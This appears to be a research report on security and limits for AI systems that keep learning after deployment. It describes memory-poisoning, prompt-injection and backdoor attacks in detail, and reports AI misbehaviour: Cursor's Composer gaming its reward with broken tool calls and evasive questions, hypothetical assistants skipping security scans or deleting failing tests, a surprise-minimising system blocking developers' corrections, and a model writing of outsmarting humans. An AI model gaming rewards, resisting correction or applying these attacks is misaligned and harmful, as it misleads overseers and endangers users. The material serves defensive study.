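# Limits and Security for AI Systems That Keep Learning After Deployment

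## What it means to limit a system that keeps learning

Lifelong learning is machine learning that continues while a system is in use and whose results persist. Many authors call this "continual learning." Most AI products do not work this way. Their developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its outputs, then test the result and release it with the weights fixed. If the product also keeps no memory of what happens in use, it is a frozen system, and the version running months later is still the one that was tested.

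A system that keeps learning changes after it is tested, so the test results go out of date. It may keep notes about its users, save procedures that worked, or adjust its weights. Any lasting change of this kind is an update, and it can alter what the system does next. An engineer who sets a limit on such a system has to make it hold for future versions too.

### What DARPA asked for and what it measured

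In March 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, announced a four-year programme named Lifelong Learning Machines, or L2M. Hava Siegelmann, the programme's manager, complained that engineers had to take existing systems out of service and retrain them for every new kind of situation. According to DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017), the goal was machine learning that improves with experience while staying within predetermined limits "that the system cannot override". One example was a driverless car that becomes safer by learning from accidents and blind spots. DARPA also wanted ways to monitor a system's behaviour, limit the scope of its adaptation and intervene in its functions.

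The programme's descriptions still included safety at first. DARPA promised "innate system limits" in *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018), and two months later Siegelmann (2018), in *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, listed "safety and monitoring" as the fifth core capability of a lifelong learning system. By October 2021 the programme had a new manager and a second phase. DARPA's *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021) described that phase as covering continuous learning, transferability and "mission life sustainability", with no mention of limits.

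The evaluation followed the later description. Baker, New and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, tested systems from five teams in simulated worlds, among them household robots, drones, cars and the strategy game StarCraft II. They used five metrics:

- performance maintenance: whether the system keeps its skill at old tasks
- forward transfer: whether an old task gives it a head start on a new one
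- backward transfer: whether learning a new task improves an old one
- relative performance: how it compares with a system that trained on one task only
- sample efficiency: how quickly it learns compared with that single-task system

For instance, backward transfer from task B to task A is the score on A after learning B divided by the score on A before learning B. A value above 1 counts as success.

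Baker and colleagues report that the systems met 52 of 90 thresholds, although a table caption in the same paper gives the count as 45 of 85. Forward transfer reached its threshold in 13 of 18 configurations, and performance maintenance in only 3. So earlier learning often helped the systems with new tasks, but they seldom kept old skills completely. This also matters for safety, because a safe habit that exists only as a learned skill can be forgotten in the same way.

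None of the five metrics measures whether a system stays within its limits. A simulated car could learn fast and forget nothing but still drive into pedestrians, and its score would fall only if its designers had included collisions in it. In one worked example, Baker and colleagues scored a driving task by travel time with a penalty for unsafe driving. But a fast enough journey makes up for the penalty, and DARPA had asked for limits that nothing could outweigh.

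HRL Laboratories, which worked on autonomous driving, came closer, at least in name. In its 2021 slides, it paired the capability "safely adapt to new tasks" with a metric called Learn Burn. *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (New, Baker and colleagues, 2022) defines Learn Burn as the average slope of the learning curve after a change, divided by the slope over the whole lifetime. The metric measures how fast the system learns after a disturbance and does not take accidents into account. The paper also indicates that the programme had not used Learn Burn in its evaluations, and HRL's own results table gives only the five standard metrics.

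HRL's design included a part meant for safety, a "meta-learned instinct network". *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (2020) describes a test of such a network in a simple two-dimensional navigation task with hazard zones. The instinct network is trained before deployment, then suppresses risky actions while the rest of the system learns to reach new targets. The system averaged 0.05 safety violations with the instinct network, against 75.9 for ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward). The ordinary learner started from random weights, so some of the gap may come from the other system's earlier training. Still, the experiment counted violations during learning, a kind of measurement that the 2017 announcement called for and the programme's common metrics left out.

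DARPA's *L2M* page still describes systems "subject to safety limits", though the programme is now complete. The programme's published metrics give a fair picture of how well the systems learned, but cannot show whether their limits held.

### The learning loop

A limit can act at several points in the process by which experience changes a system's behaviour. A coding assistant at a software company, for example, reads the company's code, edits files and runs tests. It keeps a file of notes about each project and saves procedures that worked as reusable "skills". Its vendor also retrains its weights on the edits that developers keep or throw away.

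*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes a system that keeps learning, at time t, as A(t) = (Θ, M, T, W), where Θ is the model's weights, M its memory, T its tools and skills, and W its workflow. One turn of the loop has six steps.

1. Observe. The assistant takes in a developer's request, along with the files, messages and web pages that its tools can reach.
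2. Act. It edits the code and runs the tests, which leaves a trace of everything it did.
3. Receive feedback. The tests pass or fail, and the developer keeps the edit or discards it.
4. Propose an update. Some mechanism turns the trace and the feedback into candidate changes, such as a note about the project's conventions, a saved script or a small shift in the weights.
5. Select. A rule picks one candidate, or none, according to an estimate of its usefulness and a check on whether the change is permissible.
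6. Commit. The system adopts the change, revises it, ignores it or puts it in quarantine.

The result is A(t+1) = U(A(t), δ), where δ is the selected change and U is the operation that applies it. This slightly different assistant then handles the next request.

Most of the difficulty arises in the selection step. Suppose the assistant finds that builds succeed more often when it skips a slow security scan, and it proposes to save this as a skill. The skill would score very well on the usefulness estimate. Chen and colleagues warn that local success is evidence of usefulness, not authorization for wider reuse, and that a selection rule that omits a relevant constraint can keep retaining updates whose safety assumptions fail elsewhere. They present this as a possible mechanism of drift and do not claim that usefulness and safety generally conflict.

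External data and internal goals drive the loop. External data is anything that reaches the system from outside, including requests, files, web pages, tool outputs and users' reactions. An internal goal is an objective, task or reward that the system generates or revises itself. A developer's request to fix a bug is an external goal, but if the assistant decides overnight to practise on the modules where its edits failed most often, that goal is internal and also determines which data the assistant will see next. Siegelmann's 2018 slides included a similar research project, in which an agent used its downtime to set itself surrogate tasks. New and colleagues also accepted that a lifelong learner should in principle be able to choose its own tasks, but for practical reasons they assessed learning on a task sequence that the evaluators had fixed in advance. The programme's common tests therefore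 provide little evidence about systems that choose what to learn.

### Four levels of learning

How much a system can drift depends on where it stores what it learns. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a position paper from 2026, separate frozen systems from three levels of learning. For the coding assistant the levels look like this:

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | The coding assistant |
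|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – | Treats every request as if it were the first |
| Learning within a session | The text in the model's context window, its working input | Until the session ends | Follows a correction for the rest of the conversation |
| Stored memory | An external store that the system writes and reads | Across sessions | Reads yesterday's notes and skills this morning |
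| Changing weights | The model's parameters | Across sessions | Writes different code even with its notes deleted |

Pacchiardi and colleagues write the system's internal state at turn t of session s as z(s,t). The system draws its output for a request x from a probability distribution that depends on both z(s,t) and x. In a frozen system, z never changes, so the distribution for a given request is always the same. In other systems, z can change, so that distribution can change too, and two copies of one product can come to behave differently because they have served different users. Learning within a session is lost when the session ends, so lifelong learning in the full sense requires at least stored memory.

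The levels combine, and the boundaries between them are not always sharp. Stored memory is easier to inspect than changed weights when it is plain text, because a developer can open the notes file and delete a line, while a network's weights contain no comparable line. Memory can still be harmful, since a system can acquire the security-skipping skill from the last example without any change to its weights.

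### Capability, propensity and authority

"Limiting the system" can mean limiting at least three things. Capability is what the system can do. Propensity is what it tends to do, for example how reliably it refuses harmful requests. Authority is what it is permitted to do through its tools, accounts and physical controls. Pacchiardi and colleagues make nearly the same division, describing a system's behaviour by its capabilities and propensities and treating tools and permissions separately as "affordances", because these belong to a particular deployment. One copy of the coding assistant can be harmless at one company while another copy with the same weights and notes is dangerous at a company that has given it the production password.

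Suppose the vendor limits the assistant's capability by keeping material on software exploits out of the training data, and on release the assistant is bad at writing attacks. It could still learn to write them later. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the case of a coding system that helps a security researcher and becomes fluent in exploit techniques as a side effect of getting better at legitimate work. Even if the limit held permanently, the assistant could do harm that takes no hacking skill. With the production password, it could wipe a database with one ordinary command, and it could also acquire the habit of deleting tests that fail.

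Bounding propensity does not limit the assistant's skills or access. The vendor trains the assistant to refuse requests for malware and to ask before it deletes anything, but the assistant can still gain new skills, and its accounts stay open. Anyone who gets past the refusals can use all of the assistant's skills and everything it has access to. Ordinary use can also weaken the refusals.

The company bounds authority by putting a permission gate between the assistant and its tools. The gate is a fixed check outside the learned parts that lets the assistant write to a test branch of the code but blocks any release to customers. As long as the assistant cannot edit the gate, no update to its memory or weights changes the gate's rule. Of the three bounds, this one is closest to DARPA's wording about limits that the system cannot override. The gate does not restrict what the assistant does within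 the permitted area, so the assistant could write subtly flawed code to the test branch and a tired reviewer could approve it.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on users' reactions and has published two cases in which this training changed the model's habits. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that their training process at first discarded examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it would probably fail, because it then avoided a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. Editing rates fell until monitoring revealed the problem and the engineers changed the reward.

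Neither habit required a new permission. A coding assistant should be allowed to ask questions, so a permission gate should not block them. The change was in the assistant's propensity, and the engineers had to find it by watching behaviour over time.

Information in the assistant's memory can also gain authority, which is easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store a piece of information from permission to let it influence a later action. For example, the assistant may save a sentence from a project file that reads "releases on Fridays need no approval". The note is harmless as a record of what the file contains. If the assistant later treats it as authorisation to release, the note has gained an authority that nobody granted, even though its wording has not changed.

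### What is in use in late 2026

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe stored memory as already in wide use, both in commercial chatbots that carry information from one session to the next and in agents that can write to external stores and read from them later. Skills, the saved procedures in the coding example, belong to the same level.

Live changes to weights are much rarer. In an October 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues write that deployed language models remain largely static and that their parameters do not change automatically with new interactions. In May 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues still classed weight modification after deployment as research. Both statements concern language models in general, and some products come closer to changing weights live.

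Cursor provides the clearest examples. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how accepted and rejected suggestions become a training signal. Suppose the company wants a suggestion to appear only if the chance of acceptance, p, is at least 25%. It can assign a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. The real reward is more complicated but follows the same principle. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher.

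The method pushes towards frequent releases because it requires data from the current version of the model. After each training step, Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can take the next one. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data took between one and a half and two hours. For Composer, as Cursor described it in March 2026, the whole cycle took about five hours. In that time, Cursor collected billions of tokens (fragments of text and code) from user interactions, turned them into rewards, adjusted all the weights, tested for regressions and released the new version if the results were good. Any test that Cursor wants to run before release has to fit into this cycle. In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are measures of usefulness,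 and Cursor's account does not describe a separate safety test.

Cursor's improvements also come from sources other than live data. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article at deeplearning.ai, reports that Cursor built the later Composer 2.5 from another developer's open weights, with further training on code and reinforcement learning in a simulated environment.

Whether frequent retraining counts as lifelong learning depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions that a provider releases, because they are interested in systems that adapt continuously and on their own. By that standard, each Composer version is a fixed model that is soon replaced. For users, however, the product changes several times a day based on what other users did that morning, so external data still changes the weights. Cursor's engineers control the commit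 step and don't release a version that fails its tests. An assistant that writes its own notes and skills can commit changes during ordinary work, with no release for anyone to hold back.

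## How attackers reach a system through what it learns from

An assistant that writes its own notes learns from whatever it reads, including text from people who mean harm. Poisoning means planting data or memories so that a system learns what an attacker wants. A web page, email or shared file that the system will read while working can be enough, so the attacker needs no password or access to the vendor's servers.

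### From a passing input to a lasting cause

Attackers can mislead even a frozen system through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document that a language model will read. The model may follow them because it receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text. In a frozen system, this influence ends with the session. If the system learns, the same text can become a note, a skill or a change in the weights, and keep affecting the system after the document is gone. Chen and colleagues write that "past events become future causes". The attacker has to succeed only once and need not be present when the harm happens.

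Suppose an attacker edits a software library's public documentation to say that the library has moved to a new download address, which the attacker controls. This edit could affect the coding assistant's later work as follows.

1. Entry. The assistant reads the documentation while it fixes an unrelated bug.
2. Storage. When the session ends, it summarises what it learned. The claim goes into its notes, in its own words and without a source.
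3. Retrieval. Weeks later, a developer asks for a new project. The memory system looks up the notes most similar to the request, and the claim is among them.
4. Activation. The assistant downloads the library from the attacker's address.
5. Spread. It saves the project's setup as a procedure that worked, so the address now stands in two places.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes this process with two equations. The memory after session t is M(t) = U(M(t−1), τ(t)), where τ(t) is the record of the session and U is whatever the memory system does to store it. For a new request x(t), the system retrieves the context c(t) = ρ(M(t−1), x(t)), where ρ is the search. The attacker's text appears in a single τ, but it can reach every later session because each memory is built from the previous one.

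An attacker can also plant behaviour in the model's weights. Suppose the attacker opens accounts with the assistant's vendor and, whenever a rare phrase appears in a file, accepts only suggestions that contain a certain security flaw. The vendor trains the model on these reactions, which makes the flawed code more likely after that phrase. The model now has a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests will probably miss it because the testers don't know the phrase. Removing the backdoor is also harder than deleting a note, as a later section discusses.

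The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and that was supposed to learn from its conversations. Users coordinated to make it post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Some of the worst messages came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Tay is therefore a clearer example of hostile users exploiting an open input than of poisoning.

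### How often planted memories take effect

The first studies of attacks on language-model agents assumed conditions that favored the attacker. In *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker could write directly into the agent's memory, and the attack worked only if the user's request contained a trigger phrase. Memory systems compare texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The researchers searched for a trigger that moved a request's embedding far from those of ordinary requests, into a region where the planted entries were the nearest matches. With less than 0.1% of entries poisoned, the agents retrieved planted entries in 82% of cases, and the attack succeeded from end to end in 63%. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%.

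*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that an ordinary user can carry out just by asking questions of an agent whose users share one memory. The attacker asks normal-looking questions with added reasoning that leads the agent to confuse, for instance, one patient's records with another's. Over several questions, the attacker shortens the addition until the agent stores the false reasoning alongside what looks like a routine question. On average, 98.2% of attempts put a malicious record into memory, and 76.8% of attacks produced the intended false reasoning for the victim.

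MINJA succeeds much less often when the memory already holds relevant, correct records. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a medical agent running GPT-4o-mini. With an empty memory, it succeeded in 62% of attempts. With six genuine memories, two of them about the victim, it succeeded in under 7%. The test covered only one pair of patients and an old, small model. But the likely reason for the drop is that a planted record has to compete with genuine ones to be among the few that the system retrieves, and that applies beyond this test.

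In later attacks, the attacker needs only a document that the victim's assistant will read. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models from the first half of 2026, using one reusable attack template in realistic documents from 15 kinds of source. They measured each stage of the attack separately. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored a false preference or belief about the user in 99.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. For false memories meant to steer tool use, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. Later conversations retrieved the planted memory at least 90% of the time if the topic was related and at most 18% if it was not. When an agent with a related task had the memory in its context, it acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. With related topics, the full attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of cases for conversation and 3% to 66%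 for agent actions, depending on the model.

The software around the model matters as much as the model. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways content gets into memory. An agent may obey an explicit command to remember something, follow a standing policy to save useful information, summarise a conversation that has grown too long, or turn a finished task into a skill. The researchers ran 3,240 test cases on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the same language model. Attacks got into memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES, which saves more freely. A stored item then influenced a later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool, while HERMES loads its memory at the start of every session. Multiplying the two rates for each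 type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES.

HERMES also refines its skills through use. Dash and colleagues warn that the agent treats every step that ran without an error as validated, so a poisoned step can become more entrenched each time the agent uses the skill.

Yang and colleagues tracked a single planted item through five memory systems, all using the model GPT-5.6 Luna. An outside service returned the item once, during the first task, and the attacker did nothing more. They also tested a version of the item that another model had tuned to the memory system by trial and error. The table's storage and retrieval figures are for the untuned version.

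| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the item | Later tasks for which it retrieved the item | Runs with a later effect, untuned | Runs with a later effect, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

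Most of the difference arises after storage. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session, but its searches return short statements about how things are related. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, those statements omitted the planted text. A-MEM searches the session notes themselves and usually finds it. The planted text also spread to other entries in A-MEM. With tuned text, about 63% of the retrievals that contained poison included an entry that a later session had written or rewritten, so deleting the original would not have been enough.

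Genuine memories helped here too, but unevenly. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the planted item affected no later tasks on Letta. On Memora, it affected only about 5% of later tasks, but at least one task was still affected in 45% of runs.

These attacks also work on commercial products. Dash and colleagues list cases involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Security researchers demonstrated the Gemini and Bedrock attacks in 2025, and in February 2026 Microsoft's security team described a version in which companies plant recommendations in assistants' memories for profit. Pulipaka and colleagues tried some of their attacks on public websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases and Kimi in 22 of 25. They picked attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so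 these figures overstate how often an untested attack would work.

### Poisoned weights

The best-known result on poisoning a model's weights concerns training before release. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack needed no more poisoned documents for the largest model than for the smallest, even though the largest had trained on about twenty times as much data. A filter that looks for a suspicious percentage of bad data would therefore become less useful as datasets grow.

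That experiment concerned pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, and the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish. The result does not establish how many examples would poison a product that keeps training on its users' reactions. Attackers can reach that data more directly than pretraining text, but developers can also test each version before releasing it.

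Research on lifelong learning mostly uses classifiers that learn a series of tasks. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who corrupts a small part of the data for each task. The learner has access only to the current task's data, so it cannot check a suspicious example against earlier data. Methods that help it retain old skills may well preserve an old backdoor too.

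An attacker can also concentrate on one task. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out that most standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the training data is bad. That assumption may fail for a single day's data even if it holds for the whole year's. If most of one batch comes from the attacker, a filter that removes outliers could throw away the legitimate examples.

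An attacker can also spread the attack over many updates. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker by the number of tasks K that they can poison and a limit M on the average squared size of the change to the data in each one, E‖η‖² ≤ M. Within that limit, the attacker can shift the data in a consistent direction or make them noisier. A consistent shift is dangerous because its effects add up. If each of 100 updates moves the model by a small amount ε in the same direction and nothing pulls it back, the total is 100ε, compared with about 10ε if the directions are random. A filter that checks each update for a large change could pass all 100.

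A company that lets customers fine-tune its model usually receives the whole dataset before training starts, so it can look for repeated themes or count how many examples concern weapons. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that harmful examples are much harder to detect when an attacker shows them to a lifelong learner one at a time. Each of two hundred sessions from forty accounts may look like a normal request. To see the pattern, the company has to connect the sessions across accounts and weeks, and by then the system may have learned from most of them. The essay reports no experiment, but its reasoning seems right. It also notes that written memory has an advantage, because a filter can inspect what the system kept.

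Memory filters have a similar weakness, however. *MemPoison* (2026) notes that they must accept or reject each record without knowing which others the system will later retrieve with it. One note might say that monthly reports go to the archive contact, and another, saved weeks later, might give that contact a new address. Each note looks harmless alone, but together they could cause the system to send the reports to the new address.

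### Filters that read the content

Scanning new text for attacks works best when the attacks have obvious signs. Dash and colleagues tested four defences designed for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of poisoning attempts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning did not help.

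Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, used an even plainer attack on Aegis, a memory system from the author's own company. The attack added 360 false statements in normal conversational language, for instance about how many playlists a user has. They made up 1.2% of the memory and reduced the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%. Aegis's filters catch 83% of hidden instructions in a standard test, but they blocked none of the 360 statements, since a filter cannot tell from a sentence alone that a number in it is wrong.

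*SMSR* (2026) proves that no fixed filter that judges retrieved memories by content alone can give a worst-case guarantee against attacks. The proof assumes that for any request there is some fluent text with a similar embedding, and that the attacker can search without limit. Such a filter may still stop many real attacks.

Filters seem to add fairly little overhead. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four defences on harmless conversations. A language model that screened each new turn blocked 0.4% of turns and increased the number of tokens by 1.5%. A second check, on memories at retrieval, added 3% and withheld at least one memory from 15% of questions. In a blind review of 50 withheld memories, the content justified withholding only two. Bhowmik found no measurable loss of accuracy, but the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of a few percentage points.

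### Provenance records and trust scores

An item's source may reveal an attack that its content does not. A provenance record states where an item came from, such as the user, a company database or an unknown web page. Some systems add a cryptographic signature, so that nobody can change the record unnoticed. But *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature proves only who wrote an entry. If an attacker takes over a plugin that is allowed to write to memory, the false entries it writes carry valid signatures.

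Records of an item's origin can also become unreliable as the system processes information. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways to "launder" an untrusted item. The agent may summarise a web page in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat the attacker's text, or the attacker may plant several copies that seem to confirm one another. A system that judges an item by its latest wording or apparent history may then trust it. Louck proposes recording the origin when the item first arrives and passing the lowest level of trust on to everything derived from it.

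Trust scores turn such information into a number. Attackers can manipulate scores that depend on the text, because a confident false statement scores high. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) therefore uses the lower of the provenance and content scores, so that a well-written entry from a bad source still scores low. The threshold for accepting entries is also hard to set. In tests by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues, strict thresholds blocked every entry and loose ones missed subtle attacks. A good threshold may also become less effective over time. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that poisoned entries come to look like an agent's normal memories as its behaviour adapts to them.

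When a system scores its writers, an attacker can behave well at first and misbehave later. In *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), every writer starts with a trust score of 1, and the system blocks those below 0.3. Each event changes the score by δ/(1 + 0.01n), where n is the number of events so far and δ is −0.03 for flagged content. By this formula, a new writer loses access after 27 flagged entries in a row. A writer with 1,000 earlier good events loses access only after about 290, even if good behaviour never lifts the score above 1. Both counts exclude bad entries that the system fails to flag.

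Karunanidhi measured what happens when trust affects the order of search results. Leaving out some smaller terms, Aegis ranks a memory by

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust,

with a trust of 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources. A trusted memory stays ahead as long as the attacker's advantage in similarity is below 0.7 × w_t / w_s. With the default weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, that margin is 0.175. The false statements had an advantage of 0.32, because they repeated the wording of likely questions, and the defence made no significant difference: accuracy was 31.7% with it and 30% without.

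Changing the weights to 0.45 and 0.35 raised the margin to 0.544 and raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 47.5%. But it also shut out genuine information from untrusted sources. When the correct answers came from such a source and there was no attack, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. An attacker could use this to suppress true information by getting it to arrive through an untrusted channel. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of search results that untrusted memories can fill, but has not tested this.

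### Quarantine and separation

Quarantine means holding new material back until a person or program has checked it. This gives a company time to compare sessions and find an attack that arrives in small pieces. It also slows learning, which matters for a product like Cursor's Composer, with its five-hour training cycle. Quarantine does little against a backdoor if the reviewers don't know the trigger, because they could wait a month and see nothing unusual.

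Keeping each user's memory separate limits how far poison can spread. It blocks the basic form of MINJA, which depends on a shared memory, although Dong and colleagues note that an attacker could still hijack the victim's account. It does not stop poison from entering through a document that the victim's own assistant reads. Dash and colleagues excluded shared memories from their study and still found the high success rates on HERMES. Separation also prevents lessons from one user from helping the others, and that help is often the reason for sharing memory.

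A compromise is to let agents learn privately and check each item before it enters the shared memory. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) puts checks at several points in a system of cooperating agents. Removing the check between private and shared memory did the most damage of any single removal, lowering the system's main score from 73.6% to 60.0%.

### Robust aggregation across users

A system that learns from many people can limit any one person's influence by using the median of their contributions instead of the average. Suppose nine honest users' data would each change a weight by about 1, and an attacker's data would change it by 100. The average change is about 10.9, but the median is still about 1. As long as attackers control fewer than half of the contributions, the median stays within the range of the honest values. Attackers can respond by opening more accounts, so the system needs a reliable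 way to tell whether accounts belong to different people. A system that uses the median can also ignore an honest minority whose needs differ from everyone else's.

The same idea applies to memory, where a system can answer a question separately from each retrieved memory and then combine the answers. Chen and colleagues argue in the AgentPoison study that this would hardly stop their attack, because all the retrieved entries can be poisoned. *SMSR* also offers a guarantee based on random sampling, but it too holds only if the number of planted entries stays below a limit.

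### Denying stored text the standing of an instruction

A system can also keep a suspicious memory but not follow instructions in it. The simplest way is to tell the model not to. Pulipaka and colleagues marked outside content as untrusted, told the models not to form memories from it, and then let the attacker adapt to the defence. This worked well on some models but failed on another. For GPT-5.5, false beliefs and preferences got into memory in less than 5% of cases both before and after the attacker adapted, and for Claude and Gemini the rate was zero. For GPT-5.4, it was 70% before and 84% after. A different defence, which used automatically optimised warnings, held the rate for Kimi-K2.6 to 6% at first, but the adapted attack raised it to 65%.

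Louck enforces the rule outside the model. Before a consequential action, such as a payment or data transfer, a monitor checks whether the key value, such as the recipient, comes from an untrusted memory. If it does, the action needs confirmation from two independent trusted sources or the user's fresh approval of that exact action. This is a form of permission gate, which a later section covers. In tests on eight models, laundering attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences. None succeeded against this one, even when the attacker knew how it worked, and legitimate tasks could still be completed. Louck also checked all 3,270 reachable states of a small formal model and found no violation.

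This is the strongest result against adaptive attackers, though it comes from the defence's own designer and depends on correct labels. If an attacker takes over a trusted channel, data from that channel arrive with the wrong label, and the requirement for two sources only limits the damage. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) describes another gap, which arises when a system shortens a long conversation and repeats, reorders or leaves out the user's messages. Each message still has the right origin, but together they may authorise something the user never wanted. The paper proposes checking the complete sequence of messages.

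Louck's monitor also does not restrict ordinary answers. A false memory can no longer trigger a payment, but it can still cause the system to give the user a wrong number, as in Karunanidhi's experiment. The labels are also attached to individual records, and training blends thousands of examples into the same weights, where no label remains to check. A system that learns this way therefore has to check where its data came from before the update.

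## Goals the system sets or revises for itself

Checks on incoming data cover only part of what a lifelong learner learns from. A system that picks its own tasks also creates some of its own training data, so it can drift without any attacker. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, in which the system's output helps determine its next input. They expect such a system to be harder to forecast than one whose inputs come from a stable source.

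### Curiosity and the avoidance of surprise

An internal reward is one that the system computes for itself, without a score from outside. A common curiosity reward is the system's own prediction error:

r(t) = ‖s(t+1) − ŝ(t+1)‖²

Here ŝ(t+1) is the observation the system predicted would follow its action, and s(t+1) is the actual observation. Once the system can accurately predict what it will observe in a place, that place yields little reward and the system moves on. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues used a version of this reward to make agents explore the video game Super Mario Bros. without any reward from the game.

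Curious agents can get distracted when part of their environment is random. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let agents switch it to random channels. The agents learned to reach the goal much more slowly, because the television never became predictable. A curious coding assistant might likewise keep rerunning a test that fails at random.

A system that minimises surprise is rewarded for reaching familiar states. It estimates from experience how probable each state is, and its reward is r(t) = log p(s(t+1)), the log probability of the next state. In 2019 Glen Berseth and colleagues showed that this can produce useful skills in an unstable world. Their agents learned to clear rows in Tetris because a growing pile of blocks keeps producing unfamiliar boards. In a quiet world, however, the easiest way to earn a high reward is to find a place where little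 changes, such as a dark room, and stay there.

Rewards for seeking novelty and rewards for avoiding surprise both make long-run behaviour hard to predict. A curious system keeps leaving the situations in which its developers tested it, and what counts as new to it depends on everything it has learned so far. A surprise-minimising system settles into a routine and may look very predictable from day to day, but its developers can't easily tell which routine it will settle into or what it will do to protect it. New users, new software and corrections from the developers are all surprising, so a system with enough access could raise its reward by blocking them. This risk follows from the reward formula, but the experiments couldn't show it because they took place in games, where the agents had no developers to block.

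### Tasks the system writes for itself

A language model can also write its own exercises. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model as both a proposer, which writes small programming problems, and a solver, which tries to answer them. The process started from a single program that returns its input. Depending on the problem, the solver must find a program's output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits a set of examples. A Python interpreter, rather than the model, runs the programs and checks the answers.

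The proposer's reward is 1 − p, where p is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, except that problems the solver always or never solves earn nothing. With eight attempts, a problem solved once earns 0.875, and one solved four times earns 0.5. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. As the solver improves, those problems get easier and the proposer has to find harder ones.

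The best version with 7 billion parameters averaged 50.4% on tests of coding and mathematics, up from 40.2% before training. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on problems chosen by people. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although all the problems it wrote for itself were about code. Training the proposer contributed fairly little. In a related model, prompting the proposer without training it lowered the overall score from 46.8% to 45.4%.

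A version built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B occasionally produced alarming text as it reasoned. In one case, which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment", it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few such passages do not establish that the model had a lasting goal, but the training did nothing to discourage them, because the reward depended only on the answer and its format.

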